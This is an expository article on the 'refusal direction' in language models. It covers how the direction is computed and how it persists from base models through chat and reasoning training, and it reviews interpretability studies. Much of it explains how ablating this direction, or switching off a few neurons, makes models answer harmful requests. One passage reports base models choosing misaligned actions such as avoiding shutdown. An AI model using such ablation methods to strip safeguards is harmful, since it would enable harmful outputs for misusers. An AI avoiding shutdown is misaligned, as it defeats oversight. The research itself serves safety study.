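# Persistence of the refusal direction from base models through reasoning training

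## What a refusal direction is and what it means for one to persist

A refusal direction is a vector in a language model's internal activations that points from the average activation on harmless requests to the average activation on harmful ones. In many chat models, erasing this vector makes the model answer most of the requests it would have declined, and adding it makes the model decline harmless ones. Models go through several rounds of training before release. Researchers have looked for the direction before, between and after these rounds, including after the training that gets a model to write out its reasoning. Whether the direction "persists" throughout depends a good deal on what researchers measure.

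### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its input it holds a long list of numbers, a few thousand of them in the models that matter here, and these numbers are the activations. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes the list through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

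$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}_i^{(l)}$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $i$ on entry to layer $l$. The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) term transforms the information already at that token. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Layers add to it rather than overwrite it, so what layer 10 writes stays available to layer 25 unless a layer in between cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a probability for each possible next token.

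Each activation is specific to one layer and one token, so a 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model has 1,600 activations. Most studies use those at the end of the prompt, where the model can attend to the whole request and is about to begin its answer. In a chat model, these last tokens usually belong to the chat template, the fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A base model has no such template, which makes the two harder to compare.

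### From base model to reasoning model

A base model has only been through pretraining, which trains it to predict the next token over a very large body of text. When given a question, it may well continue with another question.

To turn a base model into a chat model, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They train the model to reproduce the answers in example conversations, some of which contain refusals. They often follow this with preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other.

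A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer. One way to train such a model is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a very simple case. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each mathematics, coding or logic question and rewarded each answer for being correct and for keeping its reasoning between the right markers. The training signal for an answer was its reward minus the mean reward of the 16 answers, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. This signal doesn't measure harm, so any change in refusal under this kind of training is a side effect.

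The other way is distillation, which uses supervised fine-tuning to train a model, generally a smaller one, on reasoning that a stronger model wrote.

### Computing the direction

Most of this literature follows the recipe of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Take a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of harmless ones, fix a layer and a token, and subtract one mean activation from the other:

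$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t), \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

This is the difference-in-means vector. The unit vector $\hat r$ keeps its direction and discards its length. Four operations then do nearly all the work:

- Projection, $p = \hat r \cdot x$, gives the amount of the direction that an activation contains.
- Ablation, $x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$, sets that amount to zero and leaves the rest alone.
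- Steering, $x' = x + \alpha r$, adds a multiple of the vector.
- Cosine similarity, $\cos(r,s) = \dfrac{r \cdot s}{\lVert r\rVert \lVert s\rVert}$, compares the orientation of two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two harmless ones give (1, 0) and (1, 2). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference is $r$ = (3, 4), which has length 5, and $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful prompts have projections 6.6 and 6.2 and the harmless ones 0.6 and 2.2, so the direction separates them. Ablating (3, 6) subtracts 6.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (−0.96, 0.72), whose projection is 0. When every activation is ablated this way, later layers receive the same value along $\hat r$ for every prompt. If the model then stops refusing, its refusals depended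 on that component.

Adding $r$ to the average harmless activation, (1, 1), gives (4, 5), the harmful average. Subtracting $r$ instead gives (−2, −3), far from anything the model had produced on any prompt. Subtraction seems to have the same effect in real models. On text that Llama-3 8B Instruct had written in reply to harmless prompts, Arditi and colleagues measured a prediction loss of 0.195 with no intervention, 0.213 under ablation and 0.441 under subtraction. Ablation is the better measuring tool because it disturbs the model less.

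Suppose a second model's difference in means is (4, 3). Its cosine with the first model's (3, 4) is 24/25, or 0.96. A third model with (0.3, 0.4) has a cosine of exactly 1 with the first, even though its harmful and harmless prompts are only a tenth as far apart, because cosine doesn't depend on length. In real models, a cosine also needs a baseline for comparison. Two random vectors in four thousand dimensions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.5 is far from chance. But real activations don't spread evenly over the space, so other directions from the same model are a fairer comparison than random ones.

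### The result on 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference in mean activations at every layer and at every template token after the instruction. They scored these candidate vectors on separate validation prompts and kept the one that most affected refusal while barely changing the model's output on harmless prompts. Then they ran the model on 100 new harmful requests with that vector ablated, and on 100 harmless ones with it added.

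Before the intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests. Ablating the direction reduced refusal in every family, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga. For Llama-3 8B Instruct, ablation lowered the refusal rate from 0.95 to 0.01 and the share of completions that a safety classifier judged safe from 0.97 to 0.15.

Those last two measures, the refusal rate and the harmful-response rate, can change independently, so it matters which one a paper reports. With its refusal direction removed, Llama-3 70B answered a request for proof that the Earth is flat by politely explaining that it is round, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful response. Qwen 72B opened one reply with a stock refusal phrase and then supplied the harmful outline anyway.

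A single direction mostly accounts for refusal in these models, but something in Llama-2 7B still held back harmful answers after its direction was removed. The modified model gave harmful responses to 79.9% of a standard test set without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), but to only 22.6% with the developers' default one. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 74.8% without its default system prompt and 79.2% with it, and giving Qwen the Llama-2 system prompt made little difference.

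The experimenters chose the vector in these results from many candidates by measuring each one's effect on refusal. This method works poorly on a base model that seldom refuses, so anyone looking for the direction there has to get the layer and token from elsewhere. Arditi and colleagues reported in an appendix that base models also express the chat model's direction. They acknowledged that the direction's meaning is unclear and that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

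### Harm, refusal, and more than one direction

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the template that follows it, in three chat models. At the end of the instruction, activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, even for harmful requests that the model went on to answer. At the end of the template, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

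To check that the two directions represent different things, the researchers took harmless instructions, such as a question about how to "kill the lights" in a room, and appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The right answer is no. Steering along the direction from the instruction's last token changed the answer to an affirmative one, while steering along the direction from the template's last token still gave "No", which is also how a refusal would begin.

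In a chat model, the harmful prompts are mostly the ones it refuses, so any harmful-minus-harmless vector may mix harmfulness with refusal. In a base model, which seldom refuses, the same subtraction might capture only recognition of harmful subject matter.

Refusal itself also comes in kinds. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, among them hate speech, unqualified professional advice, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests too vague to answer. Most pairs of directions in Gemma-2-9B had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to right angles. Yet steering along any of them in three chat models had much the same effect, more refusal of harmful and harmless prompts alike, and what differed was the style of the refusal. (At the strengths in their main results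 the models refused almost everything, which would make any set of directions look alike. They report the same trade-off at lower strengths, and that is the better evidence.)

In Gemma, ablating any single category's direction turned at most about 14% of the refusals in a pooled test set into answers, while ablating a direction computed from prompts mixed across all 11 categories turned 81%. The authors take this to mean that the directions have a shared core with category-specific parts around it.

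*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 213 matched sets of prompts to compare refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. The two directions had a peak cosine between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models. Each direction had a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line halfway between them, and a remainder of 0.32 to 0.39 at right angles to that line. These components follow arithmetically from the cosine, so they are not further evidence of overlap. The shared component of two unit vectors with cosine $c$ is always $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$. For a cosine of 0.5, the middle of Joad and colleagues' range, it is 0.87. One group can therefore stress how distinct the directions are while another, looking at fairly similar geometry, stresses how much they share.

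Orthogonal directions aren't necessarily independent either. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that influence refusal, and showed that intervening on one direction can affect another that is orthogonal to it.

### Three claims under one word

When someone writes that the refusal direction persists from one model to another, they may be claiming any of the following.

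1. Expression. Harmful prompts have a higher projection than harmless ones onto a direction that came from a different model.
2. Shared orientation. Researchers can extract a direction from each model separately, and the two point the same way.
3. Control. Ablating or adding the direction changes refusal in each model.

Expression is the easiest test to pass. In the two-number example, if the base model's means are (6, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, their projections onto the chat model's $\hat r$ are 4.4 and 1.4, so the base model clearly expresses the direction. But its own difference in means is (5, 0), which is 53 degrees away from the chat model's, a cosine of only 0.6. A vector passes this test if the two kinds of prompt differ along it for any reason, even vocabulary.

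The refusal directions of two models can be more or less closely aligned, and training changes how closely. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), three methods of further training (plain SFT, SFT on reasoning chains, and a form of preference optimisation) each moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the three resulting directions also differed from one another.

The strongest claim is that a direction controls refusal, and it is also the hardest to test in a base model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compares successive checkpoints of OLMo, an open model family, and reports that a vector from the base checkpoint has very little effect, while one from the SFT checkpoint controls refusal. But the base checkpoint hardly refuses, so ablation there has almost nothing to remove. Adding the vector, or testing it in another model, can be more informative.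 Forward transfer means using the base model's direction in a later model, and backward transfer means using the later model's direction in the base model. The two can give different results, because a vector can have a large effect in the chat model but none in the base model if the base model's later layers don't use it.

### Removal, reweighting, relocation

If a model refuses less after some round of training, or more, at least three things could have happened inside it.

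Removal means that harmful prompts no longer raise the projection $p$, so it is about the same for harmful and harmless requests. The later layers may still respond to the vector, in which case steering will bring refusals back. A successful steering experiment therefore doesn't rule out removal, and checking for it requires comparing the projections for harmful and harmless requests.

Reweighting means that the signal is still there and the rest of the network gives it more influence or less. Arditi and colleagues have a convenient scale for this, the log-odds that the first token of the answer is one that typically begins a refusal. As a toy model, let those log-odds be $wp - b$, where $w$ is the weight that the later layers give to the projection and $b$ is an offset. The probability of refusal is then

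$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wp - b)}}$$

Take a harmful prompt with $p$ = 1.2, set $b$ = 1, and change only $w$.

| | $w$ = 0.5 | $w$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention ($p$ = 1.2) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Direction ablated ($p$ = 0) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Steered by one unit ($p$ = 2.2) | 0.52 | 0.97 |

The refusal probability doubles even though the direction and the projection are the same in both columns. Someone who compared only the vectors would find a cosine of 1 and conclude that nothing had changed. But ablating the direction lowers the refusal probability by 13 percentage points in the first model and 53 in the second. Real networks are not this simple, and training can change $p$, $w$ and $b$ all at once, but the example shows why projections and interventions measure different things.

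Relocation means that the outcome becomes fixed at another token. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) explains why this can happen in reasoning models. A chat model without a chain of thought goes straight from prompt to response, so whether it refuses has to be settled by that boundary. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought in between, and the outcome could be fixed at the start of it, somewhere inside it, or at the end, where the answer begins. An experimenter who measures only at the last token of the prompt could easily mistake relocation for removal. In some reasoning models, for instance, a refusal signal stays high for most of the chain of thought and drops just before the answer.

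Position already matters in ordinary chat models. When Zhao and colleagues left out the template tokens after the instruction, Llama-3 8B's refusal rate on the same harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%.

The three can also occur together. And with several refusal-related directions in play, training could remove one and leave the others as they were.

### Which model comes from which

Testing whether a refusal direction persists requires comparing a model before and after reasoning training. The most popular reasoning models in this research are six small ones that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the successor to R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, five started from base models, and only the largest started from a chat model.

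| Reasoning model | Starting point | Training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | RLVR |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT and reinforcement learning in stages, with a safety reward in the last |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (base) | Distillation on about 800,000 samples |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | The same |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (chat) | The same |
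| Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RLVR |

The Skywork entry comes from *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also notes that the distilled models never went through reinforcement learning.

R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat model, both descend from Llama-3.1-8B, but the distilled model never went through Meta's safety training. A difference in refusal between them is therefore not necessarily the effect of reasoning training. If the distilled model refuses less, reasoning training did not remove chat-model refusal, because the model it started from had none. Any refusal it does show could come from the base model or from refusals in the teacher's text. The teacher had its own safety training, with a reward model that DeepSeek trained on 106,000 labelled prompts, but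 Yamaguchi and colleagues note that no safety-specific training is on record for the 7B and 8B students.

The study also includes Qwen3-8B, which learned to reason by distillation from a much larger Qwen3 model and skipped the reinforcement-learning stages. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, also in the study, went through reinforcement learning and was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies in its chain of thought, so its refusal direction may come largely from that training. Testing how reasoning training affects existing refusal requires a model that was already a safety-trained chat model, and only the 70B model among DeepSeek's six qualifies.

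## The 2024 experiments that found the direction in base models

The first evidence that refusal directions predate safety training came in 2024. Arditi and colleagues found that base models express the refusal direction of their chat versions. Connor Kissane and three co-authors then ablated and added this direction in three base models to test whether the models use it. Two of the models did. In the third, whose web training text all predates ChatGPT, ablation made no clear difference, and the reason is still disputed.

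### Appendix J: expression in base models

Arditi and colleagues assumed, as most people did at the time, that models learn to refuse during fine-tuning. That left open whether fine-tuning creates the refusal direction or attaches refusal to a representation the base model already had.

To find out, they ran the same harmful and harmless instructions through a chat model and through the base model behind it, and stored the activation at the last token for every layer. They then computed the cosine similarity between each activation and the chat model's direction, which is the projection divided by the activation's length. Activations tend to get longer from layer to layer, and the division keeps early and late layers on one scale. (The two measures can disagree. In the earlier two-number example, the base model's harmful mean of (6, 1) has the larger projection onto the chat direction, 4.4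 against 1.4, but the smaller cosine, 0.72 against 0.99, because it is so much longer. Activations at one layer and token of a real model differ much less in length, so there the two tend to agree.)

In the chat models, the layer-by-layer cosines are much higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, and the base models show the same gap. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the representation exists before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning repurposes it for refusal.

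The gap is well supported, but the curves don't justify the word "repurposes", because Arditi and colleagues only read activations in the base models and didn't ablate or add anything there. Distinguishing a request for malware from a request for a recipe helps a base model predict the text that follows, and it could do this without ever refusing. Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal are separate is consistent with this possibility. The two are also easier to tell apart at some layers than at others. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B their directions diverge most in the late layers.

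Later work has found the same kind of expression in smaller and larger parts of the network, but its argument has the same gap. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) starts from individual neurons that gate refusal in chat models. In four Qwen models with public base checkpoints, the same neurons already separate harmful prompts from harmless ones before any safety training. The paper concludes that later training connects these neurons to refusal rather than creating them. That is reasonable, but the base-model evidence is again a difference in activations, and the paper infers that later training makes the connection.

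*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) suggests that refusal in OLMo 3 7B depends on little of the moral content the model learns in pretraining. That content forms a three-dimensional subspace, which post-training rotates once, by about 40 degrees, and then leaves unchanged. The researchers swapped parts of this subspace between the requests in 42 matched pairs. Swapping the harm component affected refusal, while swapping the rest had almost no effect. The model's moral judgments depended on more of the subspace. This causal test covers only one model, and a less thorough check on Llama suggested the opposite.

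### Base models that refuse

In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption that base models don't refuse. They gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and their chat versions. LLaMA's chat version was Vicuna 7B v1.1, which a different group had fine-tuned on users' conversations with ChatGPT.

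A base model needs some sign that it is supposed to answer, and the experimenters had to find one for each model. Qwen's base model worked with the Qwen chat template unchanged, which raises some doubt about whether it had never been trained on chats. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given Gemma's template, so the experimenters added colons and changed the label for the answerer from "model" to "assistant". For LLaMA, they used plain "USER" and "ASSISTANT" labels and dropped Vicuna's usual system prompt so that its description of a helpful assistant wouldn't influence the base model's answers.

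The word "assistant" in the prompt already makes a refusal more likely, though. A base model continues a document, and when someone in a document asks an assistant for help with a crime, the next line is fairly predictably a refusal. One reader of the results remarked that a model prompted as a "henchman" would probably refuse less often. Kissane and colleagues warned that small edits to the prompt can change a base model's output a lot, and advised against relying much on the exact rates.

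They scored an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". By that measure the results, averaged over the three pairs of models, were:

| | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 48% | 90% |
| Harmless requests refused | 3% | 3% |

The harmless row matters as much as the harmful one because a base model that produced apologetic text whatever it was asked would have refused harmless requests too.

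The 48% figure may be too low, because phrase matching misses refusals in unusual wording, which a base model is more likely to produce. Phrase matching can also overcount refusals. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of scoring refusals with human labels, using 10 prompts answered by 20 systems. Phrase matching correlated with the human labels at about 0.75, compared with 0.98 for a strong language model as judge, and tended to count answers with boilerplate disclaimers as refusals. Kissane and colleagues also read completions by hand, and many of those from Qwen and Gemma looked much like a chat model's.

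The gap between refusal rates of 48% and 90% may overstate the change inside the model, because the experiments used greedy decoding, in which the model always emits the most probable next token. Each request therefore gets one answer, which counts as a refusal whether the refusing words were much more probable than the alternatives or only slightly more. If compliance is only slightly more probable than refusal for many requests in the base model, a modest increase in the log-odds of refusal would turn all of those answers into refusals and could nearly double the refusal rate.

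### Adding and ablating the direction

Kissane and colleagues next extracted a difference-in-means direction from each base model and each chat model, using 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They added the direction to the base model's activations at every token, at the layer it came from, and tuned the strength. For ablation, they removed it at every token and layer.

With the refusal direction added, the Qwen and Gemma base models refused over 88% of the harmful requests. They also began to refuse harmless everyday tasks from the Alpaca dataset, almost none of which they had refused before. Directions from the base model and the chat model both worked and produced only slightly different text.

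Steering shows that the base model's later layers can turn this vector into a refusal, but not that the model's own refusals arise this way. Ablation is better evidence for that. When the experimenters removed the direction from the Qwen and Gemma base models, nearly all refusals of harmful requests disappeared, again with either version of the direction. So these two base models depend on the direction to refuse, as chat models do.

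From this Kissane and colleagues concluded that the base and chat models use the same representation and that chat training reinforces it. In the terms of the toy model, this is reweighting. The result is good evidence for a shared component, but weaker evidence that the two directions are the same. Suppose harmful prompts raise the activation by an amount $a$ along a unit vector $c$, and the later layers respond only to $c$. Now ablate a different vector, at an angle $\theta$ to $c$. The amount left along $c$ is

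$$a\,(1 - \cos^2\theta)$$

If the cosine between the two vectors is 0.9, ablation leaves 19% of the signal. At a cosine of 0.7 it leaves 51%, but losing half the signal may be enough to stop the refusals of a model that refused only half the requests to begin with. Ablation can therefore succeed with a vector that is only moderately aligned with the one the model uses. The reverse test gives some reason for caution, because *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that directions taken from base models have only limited effect in the corresponding chat models. Its checks include the same Qwen and Gemma pairs.

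### A second look with newer models

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeEvo* that three other base models also refuse some harmful requests, and they looked for the neurons responsible. Llama-3-8B refused 48% of harmful requests from BeaverTails, another public dataset, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 35% and Mistral-7B refused 16%.

The researchers gave every MLP neuron an on-off switch, froze the model's weights, and trained the switches so that the neurons left on would produce refusals by themselves, the remaining neurons would produce harmful answers by themselves, and the refusing group would be as small as possible. In each model, the refusing group made up less than 1% of the neurons. Switching it off reduced the refusal rate on BeaverTails to zero.

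On HarmBench, another test set, the same intervention raised the harmful-response rate from 48% to 91% in Llama, from 33% to 89% in Qwen and from 42% to 88% in Mistral. The rate measures harmful answers as well as missing refusal phrases, so a base model that stopped refusing and started rambling would not have scored this high. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

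Part of the effect is built into the method, however. Choosing which neurons to keep is a kind of training, and the objective trains the remaining neurons to comply, so their compliance is not very surprising, although the test prompts came from different datasets than the training prompts. In Mistral, the refusing group on its own refused 100% of the BeaverTails requests, while the intact model refused 16%.

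When Yu and colleagues repeated the extraction from scratch at a single checkpoint, the groups of neurons overlapped by an average of 26%. They take this to mean that the model implements refusal redundantly. Two random groups of that size would share less than half a percent of their neurons, so the search repeatedly finds some of the same ones. But the overlap is too low to treat any one group as the place where a base model implements refusal.

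### The LLaMA 1 exception

Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so their pretraining text could easily contain ChatGPT's refusals, copied from the web. Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 7B because all of its web text is from before ChatGPT's release.

LLaMA's base model also refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralising, a style Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. Adding a refusal direction to the LLaMA base model produced more refusals on both harmful and harmless requests, as it had in the other two base models. When the direction came from the base model itself, though, the answers were often what the experimenters called "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it doesn't understand the request or can't do it.

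LLaMA's ablation results differed from those of the other models. Removing the direction from the base model didn't significantly change its refusal rate, whether the direction came from the base model or from Vicuna. In Vicuna, removing Vicuna's own direction stopped the refusals, but removing the base model's direction did not. Steering could make both models refuse, but only Vicuna's refusals depended on a direction that the experimenters had found.

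This may be because the base model's refusals don't depend on any single direction, or because they depend on one that this set of prompts didn't pick out. Kissane and colleagues suggested that extracting a separate direction for incompetent refusals might require different data. Joad and colleagues' mixed-category direction stopped far more of Gemma 2's refusals than any single category's did, which makes the second explanation more plausible. Testing LLaMA 1 with a similar mixture that includes requests beyond its abilities might give a different result.

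LLaMA was a weak model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, but confusion alone doesn't explain its refusals, because they depended on the request. It refused about 50% of harmful requests and can't have refused much more than 10% of harmless ones, since the average for harmless requests across the three base models was 3%. Its refusals may still have depended on something other than harm, such as difficulty. Requests for malware or forged documents are harder than typical Alpaca tasks, and a model whose responses to hard requests more often included claims of incompetence would show the same pattern. Testing harmless requests of matching difficulty would have helped to separate the effects of harm and difficulty.

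LLaMA 1's result shows that a base model can refuse without having learned to from a chatbot. It does little to explain why the mechanism differs between the two models. LLaMA 1 is older and less capable than Gemma 2, and its chat model came from a different developer with a different training recipe. Any of these differences could matter as much as the date of the training text.

Qi and colleagues (2024) had already reported results in which the base versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma-1 7B refuse. Kissane and colleagues acknowledged this, and one of the Qi team confirmed it to them. Llama-2 7B has a knowledge cutoff of September 2022, so it is another model whose training data predates ChatGPT. Kissane and colleagues added the steering and ablation experiments and the comparison of models from before and after ChatGPT.

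### Where the refusals come from

Some readers doubted that Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were base models in any useful sense. One suspected that the developers had given them some safety training before release. Others pointed out that there was reason for doubt even without secret training, because the developers' own reports describe pretraining data quite unlike a plain sample of the internet.

The suspected source of refusals in Qwen's pretraining data is synthetic and instructional text. The technical report for Qwen2, the next version, describes using Qwen models to write some of the pretraining data and mixing in instruction data, "similar to previous Qwen models". Qwen 1.5 was therefore probably pretrained on instruction data too, which would explain why the base model handled a chat template so easily. If that data included refusals, the base model had in effect already had some refusal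 training.

The disagreement is partly about what "base model" means. In the discussion, one side held that any model trained only to predict the next token is a base model, whatever the text. The other side replied that people usually expect base models not to refuse because such models learn from the internet, and these had also learned from other data. Kissane and colleagues accepted this point and listed it as a limitation. Refusal exists before chat training under either definition, but we can't tell from Qwen 1.5 whether it arises without any examples of a chatbot refusing.

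Data filtering is a suspected cause of refusals in the Gemma 2 base models. According to Google's report, the developers filtered the pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. Removing most of the documents in which someone asks for something harmful and gets it would make refusal a relatively more probable continuation. The reader who proposed this explanation withdrew it after considering LLaMA 1. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) also provides some indirect evidence against filtering as a strong influence on this kind of behaviour. It found that filtering out text about biological threats keeps the knowledge out of a model quite durably, but that models filtered for harmful content in general were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. The paper speculates that filtering works for knowledge but not for tendencies such as trying to comply with a harmful request. However, this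 evidence concerns how well a tendency resists later training, not how often a base model refuses before any further training.

The last explanation is that ordinary text is enough. People often decline requests in fiction, on help forums and in customer service, and an assistant faced with a criminal request would be expected to decline. One of the experimenters thought the most likely source was the many people online who say they can't help because they don't know how. This fits LLaMA's incompetent refusals rather well, but chatbot text in the data is a more natural explanation for the more polished refusals of Qwen and Gemma. Both could also contribute, with ordinary text supplying the habit of declining and chatbot text supplying the wording and perhaps a more unified mechanism.

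### The Pythia check

One reader suggested a test on Pythia, a family of models with public training data. Pythia 12B was trained on the Pile, a text collection put together in 2020. With plain labels for the user and the assistant, it refused 13% of the harmful requests, and many of its other responses were nonsense. It refused 100% after the experimenters added the Vicuna system prompt, which describes a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. Many of these refusals were incompetent, like LLaMA's.

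Pythia was trained without hidden safety training on the Pile, a dataset older than ChatGPT. Its refusals therefore show that a base model can refuse without safety training or ChatGPT output in its data, which counts against the idea that all base-model refusal comes from contamination.

The jump from 13% to 100% is harder to interpret. The system prompt doesn't mention refusing, and if anything it encourages compliance. Both runs used the same model weights, so a base model's refusal rate depends at least as much on the character the prompt sets up as on the model itself. Comparing a base model's 48% with a chat model's 90% therefore also means comparing two prompts, or using one prompt that suits the chat model and has been adapted for the base model.

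The 100% refusal rate was also reported without a matching figure for harmless requests under the same prompt. If Pythia had refused those too, it would have been imitating an assistant that can't do anything rather than detecting harm. The check counted refusals without looking inside the model, so it doesn't show whether Pythia has a refusal direction. It therefore does not establish whether the clean ablation results in Qwen and Gemma depend on chatbot text, synthetic instructions, or neither. One reader reported finding no examples of such refusals in the Pile, so the ordinary-text explanation lacks direct evidence even for Pythia.

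### Later tests with known pretraining data

A better test would be to train several models that differ only in their pretraining text, then compare their refusals and their refusal directions. Researchers have since done parts of this, mostly to make models safer.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models trained mostly on web text. For the safer version, the researchers scored web text for harm, rewrote harmful passages to explain their risks, and marked unsafe passages with a special tag. They also deliberately contaminated the corpus with refusals by turning the worst material into dialogues in which one party makes a harmful request and the other politely declines and explains why. Before any chat training, the standard model gave harmful completions to 44% of the test prompts and the safer one to 11%.

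Pretraining data can therefore have a large effect on how a base model responds to harmful prompts. But these prompts were text for the model to continue rather than requests, and a model can avoid a harmful completion by changing the subject, without refusing. The intervention also made several changes at once, so the effect can't be attributed to the refusal dialogues alone. Even the standard corpus included Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by a chat model, so training on it doesn't show how a model would behave if its pretraining data contained no chatbot text.

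*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a similar effect from adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text. The harmful-completion rate of its base models fell from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in a variant with hints. Its unmodified model already had a slightly lower rate than the safer model in *Safety Pretraining* on the same kind of completion prompts, so it is better to compare rates within each paper than between them.

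Agnihotri and colleagues come closest to intervening on the direction in models whose training data is known. They took checkpoints from the safety-pretraining project, each trained with a different combination of filtering, rewriting, tags and refusal dialogues, and removed a refusal direction from each. The checkpoint trained on filtered and rewritten text refused more harmful requests than any other before the removal, but lost many of those refusals afterwards. The checkpoint trained with all four methods kept nearly all of its refusals. They concluded that varied safety data spreads out the refusal signal, so removing one direction does less damage.

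By its own description, the study centred the harmful and harmless activations on their respective means, pooled the two sets, and took the line along which the pooled activations varied most. This removes the difference in means that Arditi and colleagues' method measures, leaving only variation within each group, which may or may not line up with refusal. The vector must have overlapped with something important where refusals disappeared, but where they survived, the refusal signal may have been spread out or the procedure may have missed it. The study also uses "base model" to mean a model before the edit rather than one without chat training, so its refusal rates don't isolate the effect of pretraining.

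The models most relevant to the contamination question come from a study of a different question, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary web text and another on the same text after removing documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. They asked each base model to choose between two actions in scenarios about AI behaviour, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered text. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the training text, lowered the figure to 9%.

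Even a small amount of text about AI systems therefore changes what a base model predicts an AI assistant will do, so a small number of ChatGPT transcripts could quite plausibly affect refusals. Tice and colleagues measured multiple-choice answers rather than refusals, but their filtered and unfiltered models are nearly what is needed to settle the dispute. If the filtered model refused harmful requests as often as the unfiltered one, and ablating the refusal direction stopped those refusals as it did in Gemma 2, chatbot text would be a poor explanation for either result. OLMo also has public pretraining data, but it is less useful at this stage because its base checkpoint hardly refuses at all.

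## Llama 3.1 and Mistral: directions that transfer from chat to base but not the reverse

To study whether chat training builds on a base model's refusals, Kissane and colleagues put the chat model's refusal direction into the base model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues did the reverse and found that the base model's direction usually had little effect in the chat model. They concluded that chat training changes the refusal direction. A truthfulness direction, computed in much the same way, worked about equally well in both kinds of model.

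### The refusal experiment

The study's two main model families are Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, but it uses Mistral only to compare factual knowledge, truthfulness and confidence, not refusal. The refusal experiments use Llama-3.1-8B, with checks on Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-2-13B.

They followed Arditi and colleagues' method, using 128 harmful instructions from the public test set AdvBench and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. They tested each chosen vector on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and scored refusals by phrase matching.

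The two chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B here are Meta's Instruct model and Tulu 3 SFT, which a different group fine-tuned from the same base model. Tulu 3 SFT is therefore not an intermediate stage in the Instruct model's training.

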